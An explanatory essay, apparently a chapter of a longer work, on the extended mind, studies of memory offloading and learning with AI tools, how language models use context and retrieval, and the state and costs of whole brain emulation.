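Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They imagine Inga, who hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook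 does for him what memory does for her.

Clark and Chalmers don't think this applies to every record a person might consult. It applies to Otto's notebook because he relies on it constantly, can easily get at the information, and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry as true when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this is necessary. They thought the internet wouldn't meet several of these conditions for most people.

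The best-known objection comes from *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, in which Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of inferring that an object is part of a thinker's mind just because it is connected to the thinker. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract are connected to the muscle, but they aren't part of it. Adams and Aizawa also argue that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while ink marks mean something only because people have agreed that they do.

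Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa joke that, on Andy Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The joke is a little unfair, since no single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either. But they are right that two things can be closely connected without being parts of a single thing.

Whichever side is right, the link between Otto and his notebook is slow. Clark and Chalmers reply that someone with a poor connection to her own biological memory would still have beliefs. That seems true, but a slow link limits how much Otto can do with his beliefs. If page 12 contradicts page 340, he will notice only if he happens to read both and remembers the first when he reaches the second.

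### The narrow way in

A person reading 250 words a minute takes in about 25 bytes of plain text a second. Someone who did nothing else for 16 hours a day over 70 years would read

25 × 57,600 × 365 × 70 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁰ bytes, or 37 gigabytes.

That is about a dollar's worth of disk.

Asking for a document takes much less time than reading it. Picking one document out of a billion takes about 30 bits (log₂ 10⁹), which a person can supply in three seconds at Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second. An implant with a much faster link could save only those few seconds.

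Knowing what to ask for is harder. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold, often have unusually viscous blood. Both findings were in the library, but the two groups of researchers hardly cited each other, and nobody had suggested in print that fish oil might help these patients.

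After finding the right material, a person still has to think about it with a working memory that holds four or five items. Bostrom suggests that a digital mind with a much larger working memory might grasp at a glance complex relationships that people have to work through step by step.

People can extend their working memory with paper. Few can multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, but most can do it with a pencil, because the page holds the intermediate results.

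However, paper only stores the items, and the person still has to compare them. A list of 1,000 items contains 499,500 pairs. At one second per pair, checking them all for unexpected connections would take about 139 hours. A computer can compare them much faster if somebody can tell it what counts as a connection. So paper is only a partial answer to Bostrom's point, because it doesn't let anyone think about a thousand things at once.

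### Do people remember less when they can look it up?

People have long worried that storing information outside the brain weakens memory. *The cost of saving*, a paper on photos and screenshots, traces this worry to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will have this effect.

The psychologist Betsy Sparrow and colleagues published the best-known modern experiments in 2011. In one, people read 40 trivia statements, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, and typed them into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and the rest believed it would erase them. National Geographic's *The extended mind* reports that those who expected the computer to save the statements recalled fewer of them later. Other experiments in the series suggested that people remembered where to find information better than the information itself.

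Researchers have failed to replicate another of the experiments, in which Sparrow's team asked people hard trivia questions and then timed them as they identified the colour of words on a screen. Words such as "Google" slowed them down, supposedly because not knowing an answer had made them think of the internet. Camerer and colleagues ran it again with 234 people and found no such effect. Sparrow objected that their version repeated words and used outdated computer terms.

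Hesselmann (2020) addressed those complaints in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* and analysed data from 89 people. After hard questions, participants took 821 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 825 to other words. The data favoured no effect by about five to one.

The main finding about saving and erasing has replicated better. *Internet use, users, and cognition* again found that people recalled "erased" statements better than "saved" ones, whether or not anyone had told them to remember. But it found no significant difference between memory for the statements and memory for the folders that held them, so the claim that people remember "where" instead of "what" has less support.

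*Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* (Magen and Tomer-Offen, 2025) shows how large the effect can be. In each of two experiments, 40 students typed out lists of words as they saw them. They could consult the first two lists, of 20 words each, during the test, and they reproduced almost all the words each time. The third list had 48 words from eight categories, such as fruit. Half of the students knew in advance that they couldn't consult it, and the other half found out only at the test.

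The students who had counted on having the list did worse by 2.3 standard deviations in one experiment and 2.4 in the other. With a gap that size, about 99% of those who had tried to memorise the words would score higher than the average student who had not. The students who relied on the list also recalled fewer of the categories, so they remembered less of the list's overall structure as well as fewer of its words.

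This looks more like a lack of effort than damage to memory. *The effect of learning strategies on offloading decisions in response recall* describes work by Kelly and Risko in which people spent much less time studying word lists that they expected to have at the test. Studying less is sensible when the list is reliable, and it becomes a problem only if the list goes missing.

Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, measured how looking things up affects both speed and later memory. They asked 172 students to copy arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet. The original and the copy were never visible together, and half of the students had to wait two seconds before each look at the original. Those who didn't have to wait looked more often and memorised less at each look. They finished in 49 seconds on average, compared with 55 seconds, excluding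 waiting time, for those who did. In a surprise test later, they put 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 7.1 for the students who had to wait.

Easy access made participants 10% faster, but they remembered 16% less. In a later experiment, Grinschgl and colleagues forced some students to look as often as possible but warned them about the memory test. These students remembered almost as much as the others, so people can use an external store and still learn if they intend to.

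### Writing and studying with AI

A notebook stores what its owner has already understood, but an AI assistant can also do the understanding for its user, who may then get less practice at both reasoning and remembering facts. Clark is relaxed about such tools. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that it is human nature to build thinking systems with non-biological parts.

The most widely reported evidence on the other side is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a self-reflection tool for AI users, the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity across brain networks for memory and attention, felt the least ownership of their essays, and had trouble recalling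 what they had written.

Weaker connectivity during the task is unsurprising, because ChatGPT was doing some of the work. Kosmyna and colleagues' more worrying claim is that people who had used ChatGPT remained less engaged when they later wrote without it, an effect they call cognitive debt. But only 18 people took part in that last session, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes.

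In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise the original study's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in its reported results, and its lack of transparency. They also doubt that others could reproduce its analyses. The original study is a reason to run a larger one, but it can't show that using ChatGPT causes lasting harm.

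Better evidence comes from tests that students take without the tool. *PAUSE* describes a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI could easily answer, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. The pandemic and other changes also happened during those ten years, so the timing alone doesn't prove ChatGPT was responsible.

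Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without it, but 17% lower on a later exam where nobody had help. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and did not clearly harm exam results.

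The 48% figure describes results with the software, and the 17% figure describes results without it. An accountant who will always have the software can reasonably care only about the first. Students, and anyone who has to catch the software's mistakes, need to know how well they can do without it.

### How a language model uses a store

A language model's closest equivalent to working memory is its context window, the text it can take into account at once, including the user's request, any documents and the conversation so far. In the standard design, the model compares each token with every token before it. A context of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, contains about 8 billion pairs. Comparing them all is much closer to using the large working memory Bostrom described than anything a person can do with paper.

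When the material is too long for the context window, software can search for the relevant parts. It divides the documents into passages, uses vector search to find those closest to the question, and adds them to the context. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. *ChatGPT, extended* uses it to build Digital Andy, a model that answers questions about the extended mind by looking up passages from Andy Clark's works. Nobody had to retrain the model, and the owner can correct an error by replacing a document.

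Models can also save notes between sessions. A coding agent might write down what it has tried and read the file when it starts again the next day. It then relies on the file much as Otto relies on his notebook, and someone could tamper with either. A model that doesn't check its notes will repeat any mistake in them until somebody corrects the file.

### What happens as the context grows

A model doesn't necessarily use everything in its context window well. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, with 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens of context. All of them were less accurate with the longer context, and most invented more answers about things that were not in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of invented answers rose from 3% to 12%.

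*General Decision Models* (2026) tested three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and found that they made the least use of evidence in the middle of the text. The accuracy of Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options, fell from 93.5% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000 tokens. The questions were different at each length, so those on the longer texts may have been harder, but accuracy also fell in tests that set the length deliberately.

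A task's difficulty seems to matter at least as much as the length of its context. *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (2026) found that adding 15,000 words of context to easy questions lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score only from 98.5% to 98%. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and other models on tasks with at least 128,000 tokens. Several did well on the simpler versions, but scores fell sharply as the tasks got harder.

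Agents have the added problem that their context fills up with the results of their own work. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), most models completed over 70% of tasks with 8,000 tokens of context, and Claude-4.5-Opus completed 96%. Accuracy dropped quickly as the context grew, though the leading models were still two to three times as accurate as open ones at the longest context lengths. Once the text no longer fitted, the software cut off the earliest part, and the agents had to look the same things up again.

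Training a model to accept long texts can also make it slightly worse at short ones. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared long- and short-context versions of two families of open models, Phi-3 and OLMo 3. The long-context versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons.

None of these tests includes Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may well do better. A bigger window would still cost more to use, because the chip's record of each conversation grows with the window. The example chip in the section on speed served 300 users with half a gigabyte of context each. If half a gigabyte holds 8,000 tokens, the same formula gives the following costs.

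| Tokens in context | Record for each user | Users per chip | Cost per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.5 gigabytes | 300 | $0.11 |
| 128,000 | 8 gigabytes | 18 | $1.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 62.5 gigabytes | 2 | $14.32 |

One user's record of a million tokens takes up more memory than the model's 40 gigabytes of weights. Engineers can shrink the record by compressing it or limiting the model to part of it, but either may reduce accuracy. Retrieval usually takes less memory and computation because the model processes a few relevant pages instead of everything, but it can't use a page that the search misses.

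### A person and a model in the same library

Suppose a person and a model each have to study a library of 1,000 books, each 100,000 words long. At 250 words a minute, the person needs about 6,700 hours, or more than three working years. At $60 an hour, the reading costs about $400,000.

The library contains about 133 million tokens. A model with 40 billion active weights needs roughly 80 billion operations to process each token, so an H100 running at a third of its rated speed could process 8,250 tokens a second and finish the library in four and a half hours, for about $12 in rent. This estimate leaves out the extra work of comparing tokens in long contexts, but even ten times the cost would be very little compared with the person's wages.

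The person would remember more afterwards. At Landauer's two bits a second, three years of reading would leave them with 48 million bits, about as much information as 8 million words of English. The model's weights would be unchanged, and a window of a million tokens holds only 750,000 words, so the model would have to put most of what it had learned into notes and search them later. The person could recall what they had learned without searching, and might think of it even when they weren't trying to.

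The model has a clear advantage on questions that a single passage answers, because it can find and quote the passage in seconds. A discovery like Swanson's is a harder test because it depends on combining the right two texts. The model could read all 499,500 pairs of books together, which would take one chip about six months and cost around $12,000. Many chips working at once could finish in a day for the same price. A person would need more than 3,000 working years to read every pair.

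Each pair would fill 267,000 tokens, though, and the tests above suggest that a model could easily overlook a subtle connection in that much text. It could compare ten-page summaries instead for less than $400. But someone summarising a book on Raynaud's syndrome, with no reason to think of fish oil, might well leave out the part about viscous blood.

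## Scanning a brain into a computer

People who use a search engine or an AI model still think at the speed of their own neurons. A person who wanted a digital mind's speed, or copies of themselves, would have to become software, and whole brain emulation is the only proposal for doing that. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) distinguishes emulation from simulation with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would go through the same internal steps as the writer's brain, so it would either find the memory or report that there was none.

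### From tissue to program

Researchers first record as much activity as they can from the living brain, so they can check the finished model against it. They then remove the brain, fix it with chemicals and cut it into slices a few dozen nanometres thick, which destroys it. Electron microscopes photograph every slice, and software follows each neuron's fibres from one image to the next. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, so people have to proofread the result.

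Scanning a brain produces a wiring diagram, or connectome, which lists the neurons and the synapses between them. Modellers must then work out how each cell and synapse behaves before they can run the brain as a program, usually with a simulated body so that it has something to sense and move.

Several new methods could make the mapping much cheaper. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells to many times its size, so that they can see synapses with ordinary light microscopes. They can also stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't show. The nonprofit E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, a barcode that helps software match up pieces of the same neuron. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI system for tracing neurons, made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images.

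### What researchers have mapped

In 2024 the FlyWire project published the complete wiring diagram of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Proofreading took 33 person-years. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that recent maps of small animals cost about $100 a neuron. At that rate, mapping a fly brain would cost about $14 million.

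International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports that Google and the Janelia Research Campus have since mapped a male fly, with more than 300 million connections. The male map includes part of the nerve cord, but most of the difference from the earlier map's total probably comes from how the two teams counted connections.

The largest dense map of mouse brain tissue, published by the MICrONS consortium in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or 0.2% of the brain. This block contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and the images take up more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes). Software has traced the whole block, but by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of its axons.

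Proofreading the nearby branches of one mouse cortical neuron takes about 40 hours, compared with less than half an hour for a fly neuron. At 40 hours each, proofreading all 120,000 neurons would take 2,400 working years. If PATHFINDER performed as well on this tissue as in its published test, it would take about 29 working years.

### Flies that walk and groom

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a working model in 2024. When one simulated neuron fires, the effect on another is

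change in voltage = W × number of synapses between them × (+1 or −1).

The sign depends on whether the first neuron excites or inhibits the second, which other researchers had used AI to predict from the images. W is a single number for the whole brain, and the only one the team had to fit. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

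The model then predicted which neurons take part in feeding and in grooming the antennae. Although it was built almost entirely from a wiring diagram, 91% of its 164 predictions agreed with experiments. However, it assumes that neurons are silent until something stimulates them, treats dopamine and serotonin as simple excitation, and leaves out the electrical junctions between cells. Its synapses never change, so it can't learn.

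In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body with 87 joints. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), the software turns events such as touching food into currents in the matching sensory neurons, and a handful of output neurons control turning, forward speed and the mouthparts. A separate model handles vision. The brain therefore outputs commands like "turn left" or "speed up", and other software converts these into leg movements.

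The brain model was already public, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had not released the new part, which connects the model to the body. Without that part, outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour comes from the fly's wiring.

Lifelike movement alone is weak evidence that a simulation reproduces a fly's brain, because an ordinary artificial neural network can also produce it. In 2025 Vaxenburg and colleagues trained such a network on the movements of real flies and used it to make a virtual fly walk, fly and turn rapidly. After the release of the male fly's wiring map, people posted videos online of fly brains playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demos with available code did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned one track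 of the game and could not play others.

Nobody has emulated a whole mouse brain. A 2025 model by Wang and colleagues was trained on 900 minutes of recordings of mouse visual cortex and could predict how neurons would respond to new films. It did not reproduce behaviour or use a wiring diagram, so it is closer to the diary model than to an emulation.

Researchers at Fudan University have simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The researchers estimated the wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show single cells, so the experiment tested the computers much more than the model of the brain.

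### What a wiring diagram leaves out

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, but no one has faithfully emulated it yet. One reason is a lack of recordings. The worm's wriggling makes its neurons hard to record, and the best attempts have captured only about half of them at once. Modellers need recordings to tell which of many possible settings for a model is right, and even then, quite different settings can produce the same activity.

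Anatomy gives some clues about how synapses behave. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment on mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. Finding out how that strength will change is much harder. Synapses strengthen or weaken for a second or so after use, learning changes them over minutes and hours, and over days some disappear and new ones grow. These changes depend on chemical reactions inside the cell and on which genes are active. Imaging a synapse in this much detail destroys the tissue, so nobody can look at the same synapse again an hour later.

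An emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, treats the rules of learning as the critical uncertainty. Drugs that slightly change brain chemistry can impair memory or alter mood, so an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might be recognisably the same person but act as if drunk.

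The essay suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them in known ways, then chemically preserving them and measuring what changed. It estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. The author worked out many of the essay's figures with an AI model and presents them as rough.

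### The cost of a mouse and of a person

The first map of a worm's nervous system cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that mapping will cost about $1 per neuron by 2030. The table multiplies several per-neuron prices by the number of neurons in each brain to estimate the cost of mapping it.

| Cost per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
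|---|---|---|
| $1,000, proofreading a rodent neuron now | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100, small animals now | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1, projected for 2030 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | $700,000 | $860 million |

The $1 projection requires the cost to fall much faster than it has so far. Between 1986 and 2024 the cost fell by a factor of 165, halving about every five years. At that pace it would reach $1 in the late 2050s. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to fall another hundredfold, halving about every 11 months. PATHFINDER and barcodes might make this possible, because proofreading has been the main expense, but nobody has yet used either to map a whole mammalian brain. Mammals also have more tissue to scan for each neuron, about 20 times as much in a mouse as in a fly.

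In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading alone. Schons, who led the State of Brain Emulation project, now thinks the first mouse map could cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Scaling up to a human brain at today's equipment prices gives an estimate of about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each later one.

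Scanning would still be an enormous job even if proofreading were free. Twenty of the best electron microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse brain, or 80 machine-years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger and would take 190,000 machine-years. According to the LessWrong essay, expansion microscopy could reduce this to 16,000 machine-years and about $4 billion, if someone can combine the speed of the fastest existing optics with the detail of the sharpest images.

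The raw images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8 trillion gigabytes). At 2.75 cents a gigabyte, the price used in the section on memory, the disks would cost $55 billion to $77 billion. Compressing the images by a factor of 128, which researchers have done without spoiling the tracing, would cut that to about half a billion dollars.

### Why emulation needs so much computing

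In their 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that running an emulation in real time would most likely take 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, as Sotala reports. Their full range ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, depending on how much biological detail matters. Even the bottom of the likely range is a thousand times Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain's abilities.

Carlsmith compares the brain to an old bridge. AI developers can build a new bridge with fewer bricks, while people emulating a brain have to copy the old one. Until they know which details matter, they have to include many that don't.

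Zanichelli and colleagues consider a moderately detailed model, with five compartments per neuron and synapses that change briefly after use. The essay puts its requirement at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, nearly all of it for synapses. With 170 trillion synapses and 10,000 time steps a second, that is about eight operations per synapse per step:

1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁴ × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹.

An H100 would be much slower at emulating a brain than at running a language model, because its highest speeds come from circuits that multiply large grids of numbers, and a brain simulation can't use them. Without them it reaches 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so the emulation would need about 200,000 chips. A program that updated a synapse only when a spike arrived would need far fewer operations. Memory would then determine the number of chips, because they would have to hold 3 to 5 petabytes of synapse states.

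The essay's central estimate is 20,000 H100s, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000. At 80 gigabytes each, 20,000 chips hold only 1.6 petabytes, so the estimate relies on programmers being able to shrink the data. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the emulation would cost about $55,000 an hour, roughly 900 times the skilled worker's $60. The same hardware could run 125,000 AI agents, at the ratio of 16 chips per 100 agents used in the section on copying.

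The emulation also would not be very fast. Each time step covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and every chip has to finish its share before the next step begins. With 20,000 chips, calculating the neurons alone takes about 11 microseconds per step, and the essay concludes that the emulation could run at about five times human speed. More chips would help, but at 100 times human speed each step would last a microsecond, about as long as it takes to send one message across the network and get a reply. Bostrom's emulation, at 10,000 times human speed, would need very different hardware, because it would have to finish each step in 10 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel three metres.

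### Before or after advanced AI

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a future in which emulations arrive before AI of similar ability. This could happen because copying a brain requires understanding how its parts behave, not how thinking works. Lack of money may have held the field back, since fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

Current timetables make that order unlikely. Schons thinks a good emulation of a fly or a small fish could come within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human figure is lower than the estimated cost of a first map of a human brain at today's prices, so it assumes that equipment will get much cheaper. Schons also says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also expects a human simulation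 to take a few decades.

Eon is more ambitious and plans to emulate a mouse brain by 2028. But a large American research programme aims only to have the infrastructure ready by 2033 to map a mouse brain's complete wiring, so Eon would probably have to guess much of it.

The LessWrong essay predicts that AI will match humans' general abilities within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. It says that emulation could arrive sooner if it received as much funding as AI, but that this is unlikely. Emulation might still come first if governments halted AI development. The essay gives a rough guess of about 1% for the chance that such a halt happens and that emulations would be useful during it.

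Advanced AI might then finish the job. It could trace neurons and design experiments, but Schons doubts that it would speed up the whole process much, because so much of the work is physical. Preparing the tissue takes weeks, and neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature. Researchers would also want to succeed with mice first, because they can't scan a person's brain again if they find they missed an important molecule. The essay's most optimistic estimate with superintelligent AI is six months, but it gives a year or more as more likely.

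### After the first success

Some of the costs would not recur. If people differ mostly in their wiring, as the essay expects, researchers would need to discover the rules of learning only once. The software and many of the microscopes could also be reused. Each new person would still need a complete scan, which Schons estimates would cost tens of billions of dollars.

A second copy of the same person would not need another scan. Sending 3 petabytes over the 100-gigabit link from the section on copying would take less than three days, and the copy would have all the original's skills and memories. But it would need its own 20,000 chips, which would cost $1 billion at $50,000 per H100, the rate for Amazon's Indiana site.

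If hardware became cheap enough, an operator could save an emulation when it was rested and keen to work, run it until it tired, then delete it and start again from the saved version. Sotala describes this idea of Carl Shulman's. The new copy would remember nothing of the previous shift. The practice would raise moral questions if emulations are conscious.

Emulations of different people could not easily swap memories because, as Hinton points out about brains, the synapses in one don't correspond to those in another. Programmers might be able to merge what two copies of one person had learned, as they can with copies of a model, if the two had not run separately for long. Nobody has tested this, even in a simulated fly.

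An emulation would also keep the brain's own limits, including a working memory of four or five items and a rate of about 10 bits per second of experience. Adding neurons would not obviously help, because nobody knows how to connect them usefully to an adult brain. Sotala suggests that emulations could test changes on thousands of copies of themselves and delete the copies that turned out badly. At $1 billion of hardware per copy, running 1,000 at once would cost $1 trillion.

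Distilling an emulation into a smaller network might greatly reduce the computing power needed to run it. If the result needed only Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it could run on a few chips. According to the essay, distillation might reproduce the next few seconds of someone's behaviour, but it is much less certain to reproduce how their beliefs and memories would develop over years. A distilled copy could therefore be convincing in conversation but gradually diverge from the original person.

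The first human emulations may not be copies of any particular person. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains because no single brain will provide enough. Such an emulation could be very useful for studying the brain, but it would not bring anyone closer to living as software until researchers could also capture one person's memories.
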